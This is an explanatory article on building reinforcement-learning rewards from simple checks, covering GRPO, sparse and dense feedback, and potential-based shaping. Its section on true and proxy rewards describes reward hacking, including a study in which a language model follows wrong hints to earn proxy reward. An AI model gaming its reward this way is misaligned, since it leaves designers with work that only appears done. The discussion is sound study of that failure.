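# Building Reward Functions from Simple Checks: Dense and Sparse Feedback in Reinforcement Learning

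## What a reward function is and what its primitives are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, a rule called the reward function turns the result into a number, and training makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. The simplest reward function gives one score for final success and nothing for anything else. Early in training, success can be so rare that the agent has almost nothing to learn from, so designers often add small scores for things that tend to go along with success, such as completing an intermediate step or giving an answer in the right format. The agent may then learn the task faster, but it may also learn to collect the small scores without completing the task.

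### The basic terms

A state is the situation the agent faces at one moment, and an action is what it does there. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, from first action to last. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) separates the environment from the task. The environment consists of the possible states, the possible actions and the laws by which one state follows another. The task adds the reward function, the starting point, the discount factor and the time limit. One environment, such as a kitchen, can therefore be used for any number of tasks, and changing only the reward function is enough to give the agent a different one.

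The agent can receive a reward at every step. Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of those rewards over the trajectory:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at the fiftieth step adds only about 0.08 to the return. Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so researchers compare policies by expected return, written J(π) for a policy π.

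*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to language models. The policy is the model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The reward is typically zero until the response ends, and γ is commonly 1. For a model that works through many turns, treating each whole reply as one action is often easier.

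### A household agent and four primitives

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions of a room and types commands. Researchers were still training language models in it in October 2026. Suppose the agent is instructed to heat a potato and put it on the table. It might open a fridge and read a list of what is inside, including a potato. After a later command, it might read "You heat the potato 1 using the microwave 1", a line that *State2State* (2026) reproduces from the simulator.

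A primitive is an executable function that scores one aspect of a trajectory or state. Four will do for the potato, each returning 1 or 0 once the attempt is over:

- g₁: a heated potato is on the table at the end
- g₂: the agent found the potato
- g₃: the agent used the microwave
- g₄: every reply had a valid action format

The first is the outcome primitive, and a reward that depends on it alone is an outcome reward. The other three are auxiliary primitives. The format check has a practical purpose. The ALFWorld prompt in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) requires the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and an action from a list of admissible actions inside another, and the simulator has nothing to execute if a reply breaks this format.

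A primitive measures only what its code tests, which may be less than its name suggests. As worded, g₃ returns 1 if the agent microwaves an egg. An agent can do this even when no reward encourages it. *ALFRED* (2019), the benchmark that ALFWorld takes its tasks from, reports that a model trained by imitating demonstrations sometimes heated an egg several times because it failed to keep track of what it had already done.

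The composition rule turns the primitives' scores into one reward, and the result is a composite reward. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, write the general form as

R = Func(g₁, …, gₖ)

In that work, Func is an arithmetic expression with weights, but it could equally be a logical rule or a longer program. The plain average, (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)/4, is about the simplest choice.

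Suppose an agent makes two attempts at heating a potato and putting it on the table. In the first, it finds the potato, heats it and puts it on the table, and all its replies are well-formed. In the second, it finds and heats the potato, again with well-formed replies, but leaves it in the microwave until time runs out. The outcome reward is 1 for the first attempt and 0 for the second, while the plain average of the checks is 1 for the first and 0.75 for the second. One malformed reply in the first attempt would lower its average to 0.75, the same as the failed attempt.

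ALFWorld used partial scores of this kind to measure performance before anyone needed them as rewards. Shridhar and colleagues split the task "put a hot potato on the countertop" into three goal-conditions, so a cold potato on the countertop scores one third. On heat-and-place tasks in unfamiliar rooms, their agent completed 16% of the tasks but met 39% of the goal-conditions.

Published training rewards for ALFWorld tend to weight the outcome much more heavily than a plain average does. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) gives 10 for success and 0 for failure, and subtracts 0.1 for each invalid action. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) uses the same values. An attempt lasts at most 50 steps, so the penalties total at most 5 points, and any success scores higher than any failure. *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents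 via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives 50 for reaching the goal and 1 for reaching a subgoal, and subtracts 1 for an inadmissible action.

### From scores to updates: GRPO

A reward changes the policy only through a training algorithm. Many of the language-model experiments in this area use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation. The advantage of attempt i in a group of n is

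Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, within limits on how far the policy may move. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in the attempt gets the same advantage, so training discourages a sensible first move along with the blunder that followed it.

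Here is a group of four attempts at the potato task, beginning with the two above.

| Attempt | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | Outcome reward | Advantage | Plain average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the hot potato | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| Heats it, never delivers | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| Finds the potato only | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Finds nothing | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −1.34 |

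For the outcome reward the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73. For the average the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.280. (These figures divide the squared deviations by four. DeepSeekMath does not specify the divisor, and dividing by three would shrink every advantage by the same 13%.)

Training on the outcome reward makes the attempt in the second row less likely, as it does the attempt that found nothing. Training on the average makes the second-row attempt more likely, even though it failed. This helps if the agent later delivers the potato, but hurts if it keeps stopping short of that. If the first attempt had also failed, all four outcome rewards would be 0 and the group would provide no training signal, but the averages would still differ.

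Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel out the weights in a composite reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small and the advantages are larger. Suppose the 10-point reward above is used with groups of eight attempts. If one attempt succeeds, seven fail and none is penalized, the successful attempt has an advantage of +2.65. If all eight fail and one of them receives a single 0.1 penalty, that attempt has an advantage of −2.65. When only one component varies within a group, its weight doesn't affect the advantages, so these two are equal in size even though the designer made success worth a hundred times as much as a valid action.

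### True reward, proxy reward and hacking

The true reward is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the one the agent trains on. In the potato example, let g₁ be the true reward and let the plain average be the proxy.

The gap between the proxy reward and the true reward is hard to see because researchers usually can't compute the true reward outside toy cases. Some experiments are designed so that they can compute both. In one environment in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a model answers multiple-choice questions, some of which come with a hint. On hinted questions, the proxy reward is 1 for the hinted answer. The true reward is 1 for the correct answer on every question. When the hint is wrong, following it earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

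Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions, with expected returns J₁ and J₂, are hackable relative to an environment and a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward function is hackable if it and the true reward function rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, not counting ties. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If a policy is a fixed choice of rooms, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

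The plain average can be hacked too. Suppose policy A delivers the hot potato in half its attempts and finds nothing in the other half, always with valid formatting. Its true value is 0.5 and its average reward is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. Suppose policy B always finds and heats the potato but never delivers it, so its true value is 0 and its average reward is 0.75. If training moves the agent from A to B, the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, which is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several near-synonyms from the literature, including reward gaming and specification gaming.

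Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every policy, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable under this definition only when both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost any composite reward is therefore hackable in principle, so knowing that a reward is hackable does little to predict what will happen in a particular training run.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues in 2024, for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The plain average is not hackable by this definition, at least in a kitchen where the agent can succeed every time, because the only way to average 1 is to deliver the potato. But agents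 often stop short of the best policy, which Skalse and colleagues give as a reason for the stricter test, and an agent could plausibly stop at policy B.

### Wrong reward or weak signal

If an agent never delivers the potato, the reward may be wrong, so that a policy can score well without doing what the designer wants (a specification error). Or the reward may be right but give the agent too little information to find out what earns it (a learning failure). *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proposes to "separate the definitional concern from the training concern" because accurate rewards are often easy to write in sparse form, such as a point for capturing the king, but are then hard to learn from. Denser rewards give more feedback but are harder to write accurately.

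Rewards that look correct can still contain specification errors. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) studies a small grid with a goal square and a lava square. Rewards of −1 for lava, −0.9 for ordinary squares and 0 for the goal rank the squares sensibly. But with γ = 0.9, wandering forever adds up to −9, so the agent scores higher by ending the episode in lava. Of 1,000 random rewards that kept the sensible order, 90.5% produced a dominated policy, meaning that some other policy did at least as well at every moment both in reaching the goal and in avoiding lava, and did better at some moment in at least one of them.

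In ALFRED, an agent choosing uniformly random actions completed 0% of the tasks. An outcome reward would be correct here, but it would always be zero, giving the agent nothing to learn from. Changing the reward can help without changing the goal. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby and Zhou, 2022) observes that many reward functions have the same best behaviour and that some of them lead to it faster.

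Where the true reward can be measured, plotting it beside the proxy over the course of training helps to tell the two problems apart. If both stay flat, the agent is probably not learning. If the proxy rises while the true reward falls, the proxy is misspecified. A single measurement is less informative, because Policy B's scores of 0.75 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward could come from an agent that is one step away from learning the task or from one that will keep leaving the potatoes in the microwave for the rest of training.

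## Sparse and dense feedback, and when density speeds learning

When an outcome reward gives an agent too little to learn from, the usual remedy is a denser reward. "Dense" can mean that the agent receives informative rewards at many time steps, but writers also use it for rewards that are merely frequent, or that grade attempts more finely than success or failure. A reward can be frequent, finely graded or informative about the goal without being the other two.

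### Frequent, finely graded and informative rewards

A constant step penalty gives the agent frequent feedback but little information. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, tried one on an agent that looks at a crystal's X-ray diffraction pattern and rotates the crystal into alignment. The agent lost 1 point at every step and gained 100 for reaching the target within 50 steps. Ignoring discounting, every failed 50-step attempt scored −50, whether the crystal ended up 6 degrees from the target or 60. Faster successes scored higher, with 95 points for taking 5 steps and 80 for taking 20. The penalty could therefore teach the agent to finish sooner, but not which rotations would bring the crystal closer to the target. Oppliger and colleagues call this reward sparse, even though the agent receives a number at every step.

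The plain average of the four potato checks is finely graded, with five possible values, but it arrives only once, at the end of the attempt.

A reward function can also be informative when it gives nonzero rewards in very few states. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) trained an agent to find the goal in a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. Rewards on five cells besides the goal were enough for good performance when an optimization procedure set their values. When Devidze set the values by hand on the same five cells, giving +1 for the best action in each and −1 for any other, the agent settled on worse behaviour, perhaps because it could collect the +1 again on every visit.

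*Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (Dai and Walter, 2019) gives a two-state example in which frequent rewards don't help the agent choose an action. With the paper's suggested values, each step gives a reward of 0.89 in the first state and 0.90 in the second. In either state, the agent can stay or try to switch, which works 5% of the time. The best policy is to get to the second state and stay there, but in each state both actions give the same immediate reward.

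If we add 0.1 for each move into the second state and subtract 0.1 for each move out of it, trying to switch in the first state gives an average reward of 0.895, and staying gives 0.89. In the second state, trying to switch gives 0.895 and staying gives 0.90. The agent receives rewards just as often as before, but the better action now gives a higher average reward in both states.

### How often a group teaches nothing

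Call a GRPO group silent if all its attempts score the same, so that it provides no training signal. Suppose a policy succeeds in 2% of its attempts and trains on groups of eight. The chance that all eight fail is 0.98⁸ = 0.85, so about 85% of groups are silent under the outcome reward. (Groups also fall silent when nearly every attempt succeeds, but that problem comes later in training.)

We can then add an auxiliary primitive that half the attempts satisfy, regardless of whether they succeed, such as whether the potato agent's replies contain an even number of words. A group now gives no learning signal only if all eight attempts get the same total score. Because the outcome has more weight than the word count, equal scores require all eight attempts to match on both primitives. About 49% of attempts fail the task with an even word count and another 49% fail with an odd one, so the chance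 that a group gives no signal is about 2 × 0.49⁸, or 0.7%.

However, the share of groups that contain a success is still 15%. In another 84%, every attempt fails, and the update only trains the agent to write an even number of words.

Suppose the auxiliary primitive instead checks whether the agent finds the potato. Half the attempts satisfy this primitive too, but now success requires it. The share of silent groups is again 0.7%. But once the agent always finds the potato, its success rate doubles to 4%, provided it does the later steps as well as before. The table adds a primitive for heating the potato, which success also requires and 10% of attempts satisfy.

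| Auxiliary primitive | Attempts that satisfy it | Silent groups | Success rate once all attempts satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85% | – |
| Even number of words | 50% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Found the potato | 50% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Heated the potato | 10% | 43% | 20% |

Heating the potato is closer to the goal, so learning to do it is more useful. But fewer attempts succeed at it, and many more groups provide no learning signal.

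A difference in reward is an actionable signal if training on it makes success at the main task more likely. The word count eliminates nearly all silent groups but adds no actionable signal, so a falling share of silent groups is weak evidence that a new primitive is helping.

### Finding the first successes

The argument that dense rewards speed learning has three premises: agents explore too little without dense rewards, dense rewards make it easier to tell which actions deserve credit, and earning them correlates with reaching the goal.

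The exploration premise is easiest to see in long tasks. Yang and colleagues note that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.8 succeeds at a 20-step task in about 1% of attempts if any error spoils the result. An agent that receives no reward has nothing to update on and keeps acting as before. A reward for getting the first few steps right lets it start learning much sooner.

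But an agent can also find its first successes without an added reward term that could push it toward the wrong behavior. With a 2% success rate, using groups of 35 attempts instead of eight would bring the share of groups with no successes just below half, though it would take more computation. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found reinforcement learning from scratch unstable, which they attribute to a large and sparse exploration space. They therefore trained their language models on correct answers first. Oppliger and colleagues tried starting crystals within 15 degrees of the target and widening the range whenever the success rate passed 90%. For the less symmetrical crystals, this reduced the number of steps the trained agent needed.

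Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, prove that a good hint can reduce exploration. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Without prior knowledge, even the best general-purpose exploration method has to visit every state at least once in the worst case. Their modified algorithm also receives a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return available from each state. The estimate can be too low, but multiplying it by some factor β ≥ 1 must give at least the true value V*(s):

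V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

The algorithm makes the exploration bonus roughly proportional to Ṽ/√N, where Ṽ is the estimate and N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. It also caps its own running estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s).

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze, the goal is on the left, and Ṽ is low everywhere on the right. Then even the most optimistic value for going right is lower than the true value of going left. After a few tries the agent stops going right, so it never has to explore the states it can reach only that way.

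The theorem concerns regret, which is the total return the agent loses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. Leaving out logarithms, the leading term of the upper bound is proportional to

H · βṼₘₐₓ · √(|S′| · |A| · T)

Here H is the length of an episode, Ṽₘₐₓ is the largest estimate, |S′| is the number of states that the hint can't rule out, |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of episodes. Without the hint, |S′| would be the total number of states. Ruling out half of them lowers this term by about 29%, because |S′| is under a square root.

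In simulated mazes with a reward only at the goal, the benefit depended on the layout. It was small in a single corridor, where exploration leads toward the goal anyway, and much larger when the agent started between two corridors and only one led to the goal. β values of 1.2 and 1.5 made little difference to the results, while very large values slowed learning.

These results only partly support the exploration premise. In the simulations, Gupta and colleagues made the hint by multiplying the true values by random factors, but a designer who already knew the true values would have little need to train an agent. The hint also guides exploration and caps value estimates rather than adding to the reward, and its influence on the bonuses fades as the agent gains experience. A designer who adds primitives to the reward has no guarantee that their influence will fade.

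### Assigning credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in an attempt earned the reward. Suppose the potato agent opens ten cupboards, finds the potato in the last one, heats it and delivers it. The outcome reward alone doesn't show which of these steps mattered. If the agent gets a separate reward when it finds the potato, only its actions up to that point can have earned that reward, so there are fewer actions to consider.

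The timing of dense feedback only helps if the training algorithm uses it. Basic GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a composite reward computed at the end can improve the comparison between attempts but doesn't help separate good actions from bad ones within an attempt. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all methods for language models assign credit from the full return of an attempt, although reinforcement learning has alternatives that estimate how promising each intermediate state is.

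Frequent rewards can also credit the wrong action. If the agent finds the potato at step 12 because of something it read at step 3, and is rewarded at step 12, it must still work out that step 3 mattered. A constant step penalty applies at every step, but it doesn't distinguish between actions because it is the same for all of them.

### Pointing toward the goal

The remaining premise is that earning the intermediate rewards goes along with reaching the goal. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a score for a reward function R. In its simplest form, the score is

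I(R) = E[ μ(s) · π(a|s) · (A(s,a) − Ā(s)) · (R(s,a) − R̄(s)) ]

The expectation E is over the states and actions that the agent's current policy π produces. The score also requires a target policy that already does the task well. The weight μ(s) is how often the target policy visits state s, and A(s,a) measures how good action a is if the agent follows the target policy afterwards. The bars mark averages over the actions the agent might currently choose in that state. The product of the last two factors is positive when an action's quality and reward are both above average or both below average.

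A constant step penalty scores exactly zero, because every action earns the average. So do the original rewards in Dai and Walter's two-state example.

The score also depends on what the agent can already do. An agent that only occasionally looks in the fridge can learn from a reward for opening it when the potato is inside. Once the agent always opens the fridge at that point, the reward no longer distinguishes between its choices and stops contributing to the score.

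Devidze and colleagues redesign the reward repeatedly as the agent learns. They prove that this can work quickly in a simplified setting, where the agent considers only immediate rewards and the designer can choose any reward up to a maximum size. The number of rounds needed then grows in proportion to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. In two small navigation tasks, agents learned faster with adaptive rewards than with fixed ones, especially when they started with different bad habits, such as often choosing the wrong action at a doorway. The researchers caution that changing the reward during training could make learning unstable.

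The main difficulty is that the score needs a target policy good enough to identify nearly the best action in each state. Designers without one must guess which intermediate rewards correlate with success, and they can guess wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that a reward meant to encourage careful reasoning can teach a model to insert transition words and logical markers without reasoning any better.

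Even a well-chosen reward may not speed learning much. Dai and Walter measure a task's difficulty by how much reward an agent must give up, compared with earning the maximum at every step, to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. In their two-state example, the added rewards lower this measure only from 2.2 to 2.1. They prove that, for a large class of tasks, adding rewards of this type can at most halve or double it. The upper bound on regret for the algorithm they study is proportional to this measure, so the added rewards can at most halve that bound too.

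This result is less encouraging than that of Gupta and colleagues, but the two analyses differ in what the agent knows. Gupta's agent knows the hint for every state before it starts, so it can skip whole regions. Dai and Walter's agent discovers the added rewards only by acting, which is closer to how an agent trains on a composite reward.

Evidence from harder control problems is also modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* points out that most studies of potential-based shaping, the method behind the added rewards in the two-state example, have used grid worlds and other low-dimensional systems. In a comparison on a humanoid robot, potential-based shaping converged only marginally faster than ordinary shaping rewards.

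### Two controlled comparisons

Oppliger and colleagues compared their step penalty with a reward for progress. If d₀ is the angle to the nearest target at the start and dₜ is the angle after step t, the progress reward is

Rₜ = 100(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀√t)

The progress reward gives 25 points for a first step that brings the crystal from 40 to 30 degrees, and it subtracts points for a step in the wrong direction. Both this version and the one with a step penalty add 100 points for reaching the target. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the agent with the step penalty learned more slowly but performed equally well by the end.

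The reported comparison covers only cubic crystals, which have several equivalent targets. An agent can probably find one of these by chance more often than it could with a less symmetrical crystal, so this may have been an easy test of the step penalty. The progress reward requires the true angle to the target, which the simulator can supply.

Fu and Liu tested finer grading on language models that had to combine known parts in new ways. In one benchmark, SCAN, the instruction "jump twice and turn left" should become JUMP JUMP LTURN. Their binary reward is 1 for exactly the right output and 0 for anything else. Their composite reward is

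R = 0.1 × (share of the required actions that appear) + 0.2 × (share of positions where the pattern matches)

The pattern records which actions repeat but not what those actions are. JUMP LTURN contains both required actions and matches the pattern in one of three positions. It therefore earns 0.1 + 0.2/3 = 0.17, while the binary reward would be 0.

As defined, this composite reward has no outcome primitive, so it gives the full 0.3 to LTURN LTURN JUMP, which contains the right actions in the right pattern but is the wrong answer.

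Fu and Liu trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling eight outputs per question. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on some of their tests, averaged over three runs. In GeoQuery and CFQ, the model turns questions into database queries.

| Test | Model | Supervised training only | Binary reward | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | Llama | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 |
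| SCAN, longer outputs | Qwen | 18.4 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | Llama | 50.4 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | Qwen | 73.7 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| CFQ, third split | Llama | 77.4 | 81.5 | 83.4 |
| CFQ, third split | Qwen | 73.7 | 76.5 | 75.9 |

Both the composite and binary rewards beat supervised training on all eight tests with both models. The composite reward beat the binary one in only 7 of the 16 comparisons, with an average advantage of 0.6 percentage points. The largest difference was Llama's five-point gain on SCAN's longer outputs. Qwen did not show a similar gain.

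The models' earlier supervised training may explain why the binary reward did so well. On SCAN's longer outputs, the supervised model answered 11% of questions correctly with one sample, and 24% with ten samples if at least one had to be right. After training with the composite reward, the model scored 24% with either one sample or ten. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and a binary reward can do this whenever a group of samples contains both a correct answer and a wrong one.

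The auxiliary primitives also offered little further guidance by the end of training. On the same test, the Llama model trained with the composite reward scored 98% for including the right actions and 92% for matching the pattern, but only 23% of its answers were exactly right. Fu and Liu report final accuracy but not learning speed, so the composite reward may still have shortened training, as the progress reward did for the crystals.

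In both comparisons, the agents could learn from the sparser reward. Density should matter more when they can't, as in a small example from Devidze. An agent on a line had to pick up a key near one end and carry it to a goal at the other. It failed to learn when rewarded only at the goal, but learned quickly once it also received rewards in five of the 40 states of a simplified map, including a large one for picking up the key. Devidze had calculated those rewards from the best policy for the simplified map, so the designer had to solve a version of the task before the agent could learn it.

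## Dense terms that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who can't solve the task in advance can still reward the agent for moving toward the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this with an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a target. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving toward the target but "did not punish it for driving away from it", as quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it received reward on the part of each circle that led toward the target and no penalty on the rest.

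*Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the target was 1,000 metres away and that, about 20 years later, agents trained with newer algorithms reached it without any shaping.

### A small loop in numbers

Klassen reduces the problem to a road with four positions in a row and a goal after the last one. Each move between positions costs 1 point, the move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose we add a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still costs 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. The agent can repeat this loop forever and eventually earn more than the 106 points it would get for riding straight to the goal.

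Whether discounting prevents this depends on γ. With γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth about 51 points and riding to the goal about 103, so riding to the goal is still better. With γ = 0.999, looping is worth about 501 and riding to the goal about 106, so looping is better.

The remedy is to charge the agent for moving away from the goal. We give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the discounted change in potential at every step:

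F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the four positions on the road have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 0. The table shows the rewards without discounting.

| | Original reward | Progress bonus | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward move | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Backward move | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Move into the goal | +100 | +100 | +91 |
| One loop, forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
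| Whole ride from the first position | 97 | 106 | 97 |

The agent still gets 2 points for each forward move, but the loop costs exactly what it did originally.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a reward of this form never changes which policies are best. The simplest proof adds up the extra rewards along a trajectory of n steps:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

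Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same is true of a trajectory that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γⁿ shrinks to zero. When γ = 1, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state.

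The agent's actions can't change its starting state, so the extra rewards shift every policy's expected return by the same amount and leave the ranking of all policies unchanged. This meets Skalse and colleagues' strict condition for calling a pair of reward functions unhackable.

With discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop can have a small nonzero total. At γ = 0.99, riding from the second position to the third and back adds −0.06. But the agent must still lose its potential of 3 before the end, and the loop delays that loss by two steps, which reduces its discounted value by 0.06 and cancels the loop's total.

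A designer can build the potential from primitives. For the potato task, let Φ be 0 at the start, 0.25 once the agent has found the potato, 0.5 once the agent has heated it, and 0 when the attempt ends. With γ = 1, a policy that always heats the potato but never delivers it gains 0.5 and then loses 0.5 at the end, for a total of 0. The plain average of the four checks gave the same policy 0.75. Ng, Harada and Russell used a similar potential in a grid task, where it rose as the agent collected four flags in the required order. *LLM-ALSO* (2026) uses a weighted sum of interpretable components as the potential for agents that forage together. A potential can also come from an automaton that tracks progress through a task.

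### The converse

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if F does not have this form, adding it changes the best policy for some environment and some original reward. Parr (2024) explains in *Shaping* that when γ = 1, the extra rewards must sum to zero around every loop. If a loop has a positive sum, circling becomes the best policy in any task where no other behavior yields as much reward. If the sum is negative, F can discourage the agent from following a loop that the task was meant to reward.

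*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that the converse applies when the designer assumes nothing about the environment or the original reward. Other kinds of bonus may still be harmless in some tasks. For example, doubling all the original rewards doesn't change the best policy, even though the added term is usually not a change in potential. The same added numbers could mislead an agent in a different task.

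*Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) proves a more permissive result for deterministic environments, where two reward functions have the same best policies if they rank all trajectories in the same order. When outcomes are random, matching order doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an agent can choose a certain return of 5 or a coin flip between 0 and 8, which averages 4. A new reward that changes the returns of 0, 5 and 8 to 0, 5 and 20 keeps their order, but the coin flip now averages 10 and becomes the better choice.

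Even small changes to the formula remove the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the correct term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so at γ = 0.99 the agent also receives 1% of the new state's potential at every step. If potentials are positive and rise toward the goal, this extra reward encourages the agent to linger near the goal.

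### How the trajectory ends

In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) shows why the final potential has to be zero. In his example, an agent in a state with potential 0 can move to either of two end states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the moves are worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero solves the problem, but omitting the shaping reward from the last move doesn't in general, because the states just before the end can have unequal potentials too.

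Papers disagree about what the potential should be when an episode reaches its time limit. Grześ sets it to zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit, and Müller and Kudenko do the same. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the usual potential at the time limit because the last state isn't a true end state. This leaves an extra term in the return. In their experiments, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, that term is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With the same discount and a 50-step limit like ALFWorld's, it could be 61%, so Grześ's rule is safer for short tasks. With γ = 1, the term would not shrink at all.

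### Learning speed

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent may not reach in the training time available. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how the potential affects the route there. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after each step. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its estimates. Given the same experience, the shaped learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

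r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxQ(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The unshaped learner makes the same correction, because its estimates for s′ and s already contain Φ(s′) and Φ(s). The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual rules, because those rules depend only on differences between the estimates within a state, and Φ(s) changes all of those estimates equally.

A potential therefore works like an initial guess about how good each state is. The ideal guess is the state's true value under the best policy, which would leave the agent almost nothing to learn. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that an agent whose initial guesses are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. In deterministic environments, optimistic guesses reduce this to polynomial time.

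Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice matters. Their agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid with a line of lava that has one opening, and it sees only a small square around itself. Stepping into the lava ends the attempt with no reward. They compared two potentials, one based on straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. Both are negative and rise to zero at the goal. They also tried a bonus for straight-line progress with no penalty for retreating. The table shows results from ten training runs of each kind, using a 7 × 7 view.

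| Added reward | Final success rate | Runs that never learned | Early attempts that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 | 29% |
| Progress bonus | 0% | 10 | 8% |

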